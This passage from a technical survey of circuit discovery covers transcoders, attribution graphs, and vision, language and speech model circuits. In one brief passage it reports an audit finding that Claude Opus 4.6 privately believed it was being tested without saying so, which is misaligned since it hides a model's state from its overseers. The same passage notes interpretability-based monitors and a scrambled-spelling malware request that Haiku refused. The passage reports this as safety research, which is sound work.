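Żukowska and colleagues set α to the strength at which attack success had fallen by 90%, so the size of that fall mostly reflects their choice of threshold. The accuracies are a better measure of how well the defence works. For large text, steering recovered most of the accuracy lost to the writing and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one percentage point, compared with seven points for the border version.

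In the steering experiment, the attacks' success rates before steering are oddly similar across layouts. For "church", the rate was between 46% and 49% for all three. But when Żukowska and colleagues measured the attacks separately, the word misled the model on 75% of pictures as a border, 49% as large text and 75% as small texts. Other words show the same pattern. This could be because they tested every defence on large text, even when the circuit came from another layout. If so, the results are evidence that a circuit found with one layout can help defend against attacks in another, but they don't show how well the defence handles borders or small texts.

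Control experiments support the claim that the circuits matter. Steering along the same number of edges outside the circuit reduced attack success only after it had badly damaged accuracy, and sometimes made the attacks more successful. Steering only the edges into early layers considerably weakened the attacks, which suggests that the model starts processing the writing early.

The evidence is more mixed in a second test, where OpenCLIP had to match harmless pictures with captions, some of them altered to include dangerous words such as the names of weapons. The model retrieved altered captions at a rate of 11.7% without steering, 8.8% when steered along random edges and 4.9% when steered along the rifle circuit. Random edges thus produced about two-fifths of the rifle circuit's improvement, so a substantial part of the benefit does not depend on finding the right circuit. The other two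 weapon circuits gave similar results. Retrieval of the correct captions stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### Why gradient scores do badly here

Gradient scores did well on MIB's text tasks, though EAP had already done much worse than ACDC on Bhaskar and colleagues' larger IOI dataset. Żukowska and colleagues report a tenfold difference in circuit size on images but do not test its cause, so it still needs an explanation.

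One possible reason is the size of the change between the clean and corrupted inputs. Swapping a name changes one or a few tokens, while removing a zebra from a photograph changes many patches. By the formula Zhang and Wang use for their correction, doubling the change doubles a gradient estimate but quadruples its main error. They tested only language models, and it is unknown whether the errors are larger for inpainted photographs.

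In the Vi-CD experiments, EAP-IG consistently did better than EAP, which is some indirect evidence that curvature is part of the problem. Increasing the number of steps from 3 to 10 made little difference, so averaging over too few steps is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap.

Another explanation is the transformer architecture. According to *LibraGrad* (2024), several components of modern transformers unbalance the gradients that flow back through them, whereas classical convolutional networks avoid this. Correcting the imbalance improved every gradient-based method in tests on 8 architectures and helped far more than integrated gradients did. This would fit the good results of gradient scores in convolutional networks. But the tests measured the importance of each part of the input image, not of the edges in a circuit. The architecture alone also cannot explain why the same scores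 do better on text, because GPT-2 is a transformer too.

The shared attention input may also worsen the gradient methods' results. The gradient at that input combines effects on the queries, keys and values of 12 heads, and opposite effects can cancel out. Żukowska and colleagues ran the gradient methods only on the reduced graph, so their results cannot separate the effect of the shared input from a general problem with photographs. Running EAP-IG on ViT-B with all 32,491 edges would help to distinguish the two.

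Finally, scoring edges separately may be the problem, even if the scores are accurate. If two edges carry the same information, Vi-CD, like ACDC, removes one and then keeps the other. A gradient method might give both a low score and lose both. To test this directly, one could patch each of the 2,041 edges by itself in the full model and build circuits from the exact effects. If these circuits were as small and accurate as Vi-CD's, the problem would be inaccurate gradient estimates. Better estimates would not help if the circuits were as poor as EAP's. The test would take only about as many runs of the model as one Vi-CD search.

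## Tracing circuits through learned features

Even a small, accurate circuit can be hard to interpret, because a single node may have several unrelated functions. For example, if a circuit contains the AlexNet filter that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, the circuit doesn't show which response matters there. One remedy is to train a second network to break the first network's activations into narrower features, then look for circuits among those features. Here, a feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

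### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x, which is a list of numbers, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a feature's fixed pattern, f is how strongly that feature is active on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, which is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 features for every number in x. Training makes the error small but penalises activity, so nearly every f is zero on any one input. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will stand for one thing. Training doesn't guarantee this, but raters hired by Marks and colleagues found features much easier to interpret than neurons.

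A transcoder also has a large dictionary and few active features, but it receives an MLP's input and learns to predict that MLP's output. An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder imitates a computation. The difference matters for circuits. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and another after it lie the MLP's own neurons, which respond nonlinearly, so the strength of the link depends on what else is active. Transcoder features take the place of those neurons. (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders for this reason in a model that handles both pictures and text.)

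### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They then search for circuits in four steps.

1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted input, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and rewrite every activation as features plus an error. Each feature and each error term becomes a node.
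2. Estimate from gradients how much patching each node would change the measure, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Do the same for the edges between them.

For step 2 they use integrated gradients on each node's own value, with ten points, because a single gradient gave estimates that were too low in the first layers.

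On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because an error term counts as one node but holds a list of numbers. The errors make up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

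Raising the threshold gave a circuit small enough to label in full, with 86 nodes for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number past it. This is a clear account of how the model picks "does" over "do", but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, because most of the performance depends on nodes that the higher threshold removed.

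A practical test gives better evidence that people can read the features correctly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which did not require knowing beforehand that gender was the problem. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining, while the match with gender fell to 52.0%, close to chance.

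### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a graph for a single prompt rather than for a whole task. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
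2. Swap the model's MLPs for the transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add back the transcoder's errors. Freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors that normalise the residual stream, at the values they have in the original model.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later one.
5. Prune the graph.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

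After step 2, the largest transcoder for the research model, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder. On average, 88 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, with 30 million features, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the error was 21.7%.

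After step 3, the output must match the original exactly, because the added errors correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The match is therefore no evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do.

Freezing makes step 4 simple because everything between two features is now linear. The effect of feature s on feature t is s's activation times a fixed weight. If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to t's input, and t's total input is the sum of such contributions. These direct effects have none of the curvature that makes gradient estimates of patching inaccurate, but the curvature would return if a change were large enough to push a feature across the threshold at which it becomes active.

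Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence of each node on every other, by paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and that one supplies 0.4 of the output's, the path through both counts for 0.2. They keep the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but about one edge in 500.

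For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the final digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas the same pattern, using 6 + 6, predicts 92.

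Broader tests also gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the frozen replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about nearby steps but less reliable for long chains.

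Training the transcoder takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 for the 9-billion version. But one transcoder can be reused for every later prompt, whereas Edge Pruning used 1,100 GPU-hours to find a single circuit in CodeLlama-13B. Anthropic has released an open-source library for making the graphs, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work.

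### Errors, attention and silent features

The errors from step 3 appear in the graph as separate nodes. They affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders are least well trained for unusual prompts like this one, which are often the prompts safety researchers care about.

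Freezing attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended there. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits how the model found it, which was by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. For the same reason, an attribution graph would not explain what directs the name movers' attention in the IOI circuit. ACDC and the other edge methods can find the heads responsible because they do not hold attention fixed.

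Third, the graph omits features that are inactive on the prompt. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why those features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so they needed matched inputs, which the method does not otherwise require.

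The cross-layer design can also simplify too much. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model does build up the signal step by step.

### Features in vision transformers

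Photographs add a problem of scale because a vision transformer processes hundreds of patches, while a typical test sentence has about a dozen words. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) handle this by simplifying the circuit. They train SAEs only on the residual stream, average each feature over all the patches, and connect features in neighbouring layers directly, without modelling the attention heads and MLPs in between. The search starts with the k most important features in the last layer. In each layer below, it keeps the k features with the strongest estimated effects on those already chosen.

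The estimates come from gradients, so Kim and colleagues extended the LibraGrad correction to features inside the model. The table gives the circuits' faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images, as a percentage averaged over many circuit sizes. ViT is an ImageNet classifier.

| Circuit | ViT, neurons | ViT, features | CLIP, neurons | CLIP, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.9 | 30.2 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
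| Chosen by total effect | 23.0 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 50.7 |
| Chosen by effect on nodes already in the circuit | 26.3 | 74.2 | 30.2 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 61.4 | 94.1 | 32.4 | 82.3 |

The last row may help explain why gradient scores did so much worse than Vi-CD. Correcting the gradients helped a great deal in three of the four columns, so poor gradients seem to damage circuits in vision transformers. Whether the correction would close the gap for circuits of heads and MLPs is untested. Features also did much better than neurons, but this comparison is unfair in the same way as Marks and colleagues' because error terms can again be nodes.

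With three features per layer, the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple is easy to follow. Features for green dominate the early layers, features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector out of line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does, although the two networks have very different designs.

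Kim and colleagues then used the circuits to correct a bias. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the classifier had learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. For this class and six others with similar known biases, they took the circuit for one picture per class, found the misleading feature and removed it. They measured how well the model's scores separated pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). SpuFix, a method that analyses the full training set for each class, reached 0.917. Getting most of SpuFix's gain from one picture per class is impressive. But Kim and colleagues knew which classes had a problem and chose pictures that showed it, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method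 can find biases that nobody suspects.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested Anthropic's type of transcoder on CLIP. Besides the patches, CLIP's image model has one extra token, whose final value determines the answer. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with the transcoder's for that token alone, in all 12 layers, changed accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 80.4% to 80.9%. Replacing them for the patches too lowered it to 68.9%. The first result is weaker evidence that the transcoder can replace the MLPs, because the original MLPs were still processing the patches. A version of CLIP with smaller patches lost much less accuracy, dropping from 84.3% to between 80.9% and 83.1% with the two better types of transcoder.

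Researchers can also use features to compare models whose neurons do not correspond. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) train a cross-layer transcoder on two vision models at once, so that a single feature can describe activity in both. They call the result Universal Circuits. When they prune each model's circuit for a class, such as "rabbit", the features that remain in both circuits, typically a few hundred, give 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. Hundreds of other features exist in both models but remain in only one model's circuit after pruning. They also transfer a class from one model to the other without further training the second.

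That transfer is the most persuasive of these results, because it would probably fail if the shared features were only a convenient description. The percentages are harder to judge because they compare the shared features with the full circuit rather than the original model, and because a transcoder that must use one dictionary for two models may make them look more alike than they are.

### The case for plain neurons

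All of this work assumes that neurons are too tangled to use directly. Cammarata (2026) disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the InceptionV1 car circuit with Olah, and they interpreted the spread of the car feature into dog neurons as superposition. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, because no later neuron reads the combination. With a better architecture and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90% of cases had one main function.

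Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In Ameisen and colleagues' research model, by contrast, transcoder features scored well above neurons on automated interpretability tests, even after the team discarded the neurons' weaker activity. But Arora and colleagues found that circuits in language models can also be sparse when neurons are the nodes. If neurons are good enough, researchers can skip the transcoder and avoid both the error nodes and the doubt about whether the replacement works like the original, though they would still have to explain attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead changes the model itself, by training it with most of its weights at zero.

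A readable feature does not prove that a mechanism is real. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Conmy and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind when they tried ACDC on a shuffled network.

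### A change of priorities

Two of the leading teams have since moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, is a co-author.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated December 3, 2026, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, the programme behind attribution graphs. Over the past year it has given priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches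 less, and that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one of these tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They jointly train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The tool resembles an SAE with sentences in place of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers still need a circuit, however,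 because a description of one activation does not show which parts of the network produced that activation or what those parts affect next.

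## The same task in text and in images

EAP-IG did well on text, but on photographs it needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD. The photographs may not be the cause, because ViT-B also differs from GPT-2 in its training and task, and researchers corrupt the two models' inputs differently. A vision-language model allows a more controlled comparison because it can receive the same problem as a picture or as text.

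In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) built five pairs of tasks on this principle. For counting, the model sees a picture of objects or reads a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and has to say how many are trees. The other tasks are arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

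They studied Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In each model, an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. The comparison therefore uses the same language model weights for text and images, but it is not perfectly even because only pictures pass through the encoder.

The models were usually more accurate on text. Qwen solved 99.2% of the typed calculations and 67.6% of the same kind shown as pictures. Pixtral was an exception on two tasks, including counting, where it got 66.1% right with pictures and 49.3% with lists.

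Preparing the pictures took a lot of manual work. The image generator often drew the wrong number of objects, so the researchers checked every counting picture and discarded the incorrect ones. They also removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

### Two circuits for each task

Nikankin and colleagues scored every attention head and every MLP neuron at each position in the prompt, using the node version of EAP-IG with five steps. The corrupted input was another prompt from the same task with a different answer. They kept the highest-scoring components and took the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeded 80% on prompts they had not used in the search.

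The picture circuits were larger in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the same size in the other. On average, they contained about 13% of the components, against 5% for text. The researchers expected this because pictures take up more tokens. But gradient errors may also contribute, as they may have on ViT-B, because the corrupted input is an entirely different picture. Without a slower search like ACDC on the same prompts, one cannot tell whether pictures need larger circuits or whether the method includes more unnecessary components for them.

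The 80% rule was also rather coarse, because the reported circuit sizes jump from 10% to 20%. Pixtral's 20% circuit for recalling facts from photographs has a faithfulness of 94.6%, so a smaller one might well have passed.

### Overlap and interchange

To compare the circuits, the researchers divided each prompt into the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the query (the question) and the final token, where the model generates its answer. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they corrected for this with random circuits of the same sizes:

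overlap = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits).

They then swapped parts between the circuits. For example, they replaced the picture circuit's components at the query positions with the text circuit's and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on pictures. They did the reverse for text and averaged the two results.

| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Faithfulness after a swap |
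|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | No better than with random components |
| Query | 12% | Nearly unchanged |
| Final token | 38% | Nearly unchanged |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely different components for images and text. They find that the components handling the question and the answer still do equivalent work, and that only those processing the data differ in function.

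The swaps are stronger evidence than the low overlap, and they make the overlap harder to interpret. If the text circuit's query components also work for images, then at least two sets of components can perform the task, and the search returned one of them for each kind of input. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found the same problem within a single text task. A low overlap can therefore result from redundancy in the model as easily as from a real separation between images and text.

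The overlap score (IoU) has other weaknesses. Circuits of unequal size cannot reach 1, the score for a perfect match, and a circuit that lies entirely inside another four times its size scores only 0.25. The score also depends on whether the nodes are whole components or neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in text models. With whole components as nodes, the circuits overlapped substantially in every model. With neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of science questions.

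The overlap is much higher when measured by counting active neurons. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained for mathematics and its vision-language relative share 74.5% of the neurons active in either model on reasoning problems. This does not contradict the low overlap between circuits, because an active neuron need not affect the answer.

The order of the prompt also limits the data result, because the picture comes before the question and the question therefore cannot influence the visual tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) puts the question first. In the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple classifier could then detect from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. When the text before the picture contained no question,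 the classifier did no better than chance. Adding the corresponding direction to an object's visual tokens, or subtracting it, changed the model's answer as intended in about 60% of counting trials and nearly all trials of two other tasks. With the question first, the data part of a circuit would probably include some of the computation that Nikankin and colleagues found at the query positions.

### Feeding late layers back into early ones

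The circuits differed in function in the data part, so the researchers looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap. At each layer, they compared every visual token with the tokens of the matching text and recorded its highest similarity. The similarity rose with depth, but it became high only after later positions had already taken information from the image. They suspected that the visual tokens became text-like too late to be useful.

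The proposed remedy, back-patching, runs the model twice. The first run records the visual tokens' activations in a few late layers, and the second run inserts them at earlier layers. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

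The gain was uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on judging sentiment, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, while no model improved by more than 2.4 points on recalling facts. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported results for the best. They don't describe using separate prompts to choose the pair, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might help by itself. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, which are already text and so can't benefit from becoming more text-like. The gains were smaller than for visual tokens in roughly 79% of cases. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the alternative, and for factual recall in Qwen and Gemma the text control did better more than half the time.

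*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in 14 vision-language models, using only pictures whose subject the model could name. Eleven recalled facts less accurately from pictures than their language models did from text. In text, the language models relied on early layers at the subject's name and on middle-to-late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two sites for pictures. Three LLaVA models, which add an image encoder to an existing language model, used only the later site.

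To test whether the early site was what the LLaVA models lacked, they took questions that only the text model had answered correctly and inserted the text model's early MLP outputs into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching recovered 13%. The comparison slightly disadvantages back-patching, because each model had one fixed choice of layers, but it gives no sign that back-patching repairs factual recall in these models.

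The result for Gemma-3-12B seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap at the data positions in the same model. This is likely because Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP layers, and one MLP can matter for both pictures and names even if it processes them with different neurons.

Other studies question whether visual tokens become meaningful so late. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) matched visual tokens with words in full sentences, using the words' representations from many layers. Across 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens had an interpretable match. Visual tokens in the earliest layers were most similar to text from the middle layers. Nikankin and colleagues compared pictures and text at the same layer, so their low scores in early layers may partly reflect this mismatch in depth rather than a lack of meaning.

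*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) goes further and argues that visual tokens barely change inside the language model. In PaliGemma, copying their early activations into the last layers hardly affected the output (a KL divergence of 0.20), while doing the same for text tokens changed it drastically (34.23). But the effect for visual tokens would also be small if the model had already extracted the information it needed from them before the last layers. Copying their early activations into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89), which fits this explanation.

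### Tracing features in Gemma-3-4B

None of these experiments shows what the components represent. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* addresses this by applying transcoders and attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model above. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers on text, captioned photographs, and questions about pictures. The graphs begin with the visual tokens, so they leave out the image encoder.

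Features in the early layers mostly responded either to pictures or to text. Features that combined the two appeared only from about layer 20, although some features for numerals seemed to combine visual and textual meaning earlier. This fits the gradual alignment in Nikankin and colleagues' models. Some associations also appeared to be purely visual. For example, a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, and a picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions.

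For a picture of the sum 1 + 2, the graph contained visual features for the numeral 3, which suggests that the model works out part of the answer visually. It also contained more abstract features for mathematical operations in later layers, and these may do the addition instead. The researchers say it is hard to tell a feature that helps to compute an answer from one that merely represents it.

They also traced a well-known error, in which the model answers "5" when shown a hand with six fingers. A visual feature for hands led directly to features for the number 5 and to the answer. They found no feature in the graph for six objects, and the model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7. This shows how the wrong answer arises but doesn't explain why the right one is missing. Because the graph starts after the encoder, it can't show whether the encoder failed to pass on information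 about the sixth finger or the language model failed to use it.

To test the circuits, the researchers changed features and watched the output. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features have the expected effect in the replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues also made such changes in the original model, but these researchers used only the replacement model and judged the results by inspection. It is less certain that Gemma itself would respond in the same way.

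The method still depends heavily on people, who must interpret the features and group those with similar functions. Interpreting visual features is especially laborious because each picture produces 256 visual tokens, many of them uninformative. Computing a graph takes 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, but collecting examples to interpret its roughly 1,000 features takes 20 GPU-hours.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) made further measurements on the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They used transcoders to find the parts of a picture that mattered most for a word in its caption. Removing those parts lowered the word's probability more than removing the parts chosen by SAEs. When the question had nothing to do with the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing the chosen parts made almost no difference. They also tried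 to predict false answers from measures of the graphs' shape, such as the distance between connected tokens. On 150 examples, the predictions had an area under the curve of 0.68 (0.5 is chance), which is too low for a useful detector.

### Speech and video

The paired design also works for speech, where the two versions of a task can match more closely because a program can read the same sentence aloud. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used it on two models that accept text and audio, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. At the query and final positions, the text and audio circuits overlapped by 0.54 to 0.89, far more than in the picture experiments. At the data positions, the overlap was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio but over 0.40 in Ultravox.

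Swapping the data parts nevertheless ruined the circuits in both models, so two circuits can share many components without doing the same work. The image experiments showed that circuits can also be interchangeable when they share few components.

Cho and colleagues then gave the models a text and a recording that contradicted each other. With one type of contradiction, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 33% of the time before they disabled the text circuit at the text's positions, and 82% of the time afterward. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. A simpler explanation is that disabling the circuit removed the evidence for the text's answer, so the model had only the recording to help it choose between two options.

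*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applied DiscoGP to two speech encoders, without a matching text task. On vowel recognition, the full Wav2Vec 2.0 encoder with a trained classifier on top reached 55.3% accuracy, while a circuit with 3.1% of its weights and 0.6% of its edges reached 85.6%. With a 30-point advantage, the circuit is not simply reproducing what the full model does. DiscoGP even found a circuit that scored 74.3% in a network with random weights, so choosing the masks is itself a powerful form of training. The circuit from the pretrained encoder still scored higher, which suggests that it uses something the encoder had learned.

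There is much less work on video. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) patched activations by hand in a video transformer, using one clip of a bowling strike and one of a gutter ball. The model labels both clips "bowling", but their activations grow further apart from layer 5 onwards, and patching suggested that the MLPs contribute most to this. Chereddy interprets the difference as a representation of success and failure. With only two clips, the difference could equally reflect anything else that distinguishes them, and a simple classifier could already tell them apart at the first layer.

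## Testing whether a circuit is right

A circuit can do a task well without showing how the network does it. For example, the vowel circuit from Wav2Vec 2.0 beat the full encoder by 30 percentage points. Researchers use several tests to check whether a circuit reflects how the network works. The weakest compares the circuit's output with the model's. The strongest compares the circuit itself with a known correct circuit, which exists only for specially built networks.

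### Faithfulness on new inputs

The usual first test measures a circuit's faithfulness on inputs the search did not use, as MIB does with its hidden questions. A circuit that passes has enough edges to reproduce the model's average behaviour, at least for that kind of input and that method of patching the edges outside it. If the circuit does well on the search examples but badly on new ones, the search has probably overfitted to its sample. A circuit that does badly on both either lacks something the model uses or has been disturbed by the patching.

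The faithfulness score is sensitive to how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed this for the hand-found IOI circuit in their paper *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Using values from corrupted sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

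Scores also varied widely around the average. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. A circuit's errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, so that it matches the model on average.

Miller and colleagues argue that the patching method partly defines the task. In the tracr model that computes proportions, for example, one edge of the reference circuit carries only information about position, so replacing its value with zero affects the output, but replacing it with the value from another input does not. ACDC scored low on the tracr models with corrupted inputs because it was graded against circuits defined by replacement with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the edges that matter under corrupted inputs as the reference, ACDC recovered both circuits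 perfectly. The tracr results are therefore only weak evidence against using corrupted inputs.

A test can also include too much in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, instead of keeping only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out that each research group's code uses its own fixed patching method, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Their software reports several checks instead of one score.

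*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a statistical test of whether a circuit is equivalent to the model. If they are equivalent, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts, and the test allows this fraction to differ from one half by up to 0.1. None of the four circuits that people had found in trained models passed. The test measures how often one outscores the other but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit could pass and still score far from the model on every prompt.

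### Removing the circuit

A second test patches the circuit and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If performance collapses, the model depends on at least some of the circuit's edges, but not necessarily all of them, since a circuit with one vital edge and a thousand useless ones would also pass. If performance survives, the model can produce the answer another way, such as through the backup name movers.

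Shi and colleagues also use a stricter test. If the circuit alone is responsible for the task, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. They measured the dependence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the dependence that arises by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the pairings many times. The hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring failed this test, so the parts of the model outside them still carry information relevant to the task.

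Shi and colleagues also found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, patching the whole model with corrupted values did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This is likely because a fully corrupted run is consistent, while a half-corrupted one combines signals that never occur together. The odd result disappeared when they patched with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, particularly when using corrupted inputs.

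### Comparison with random circuits

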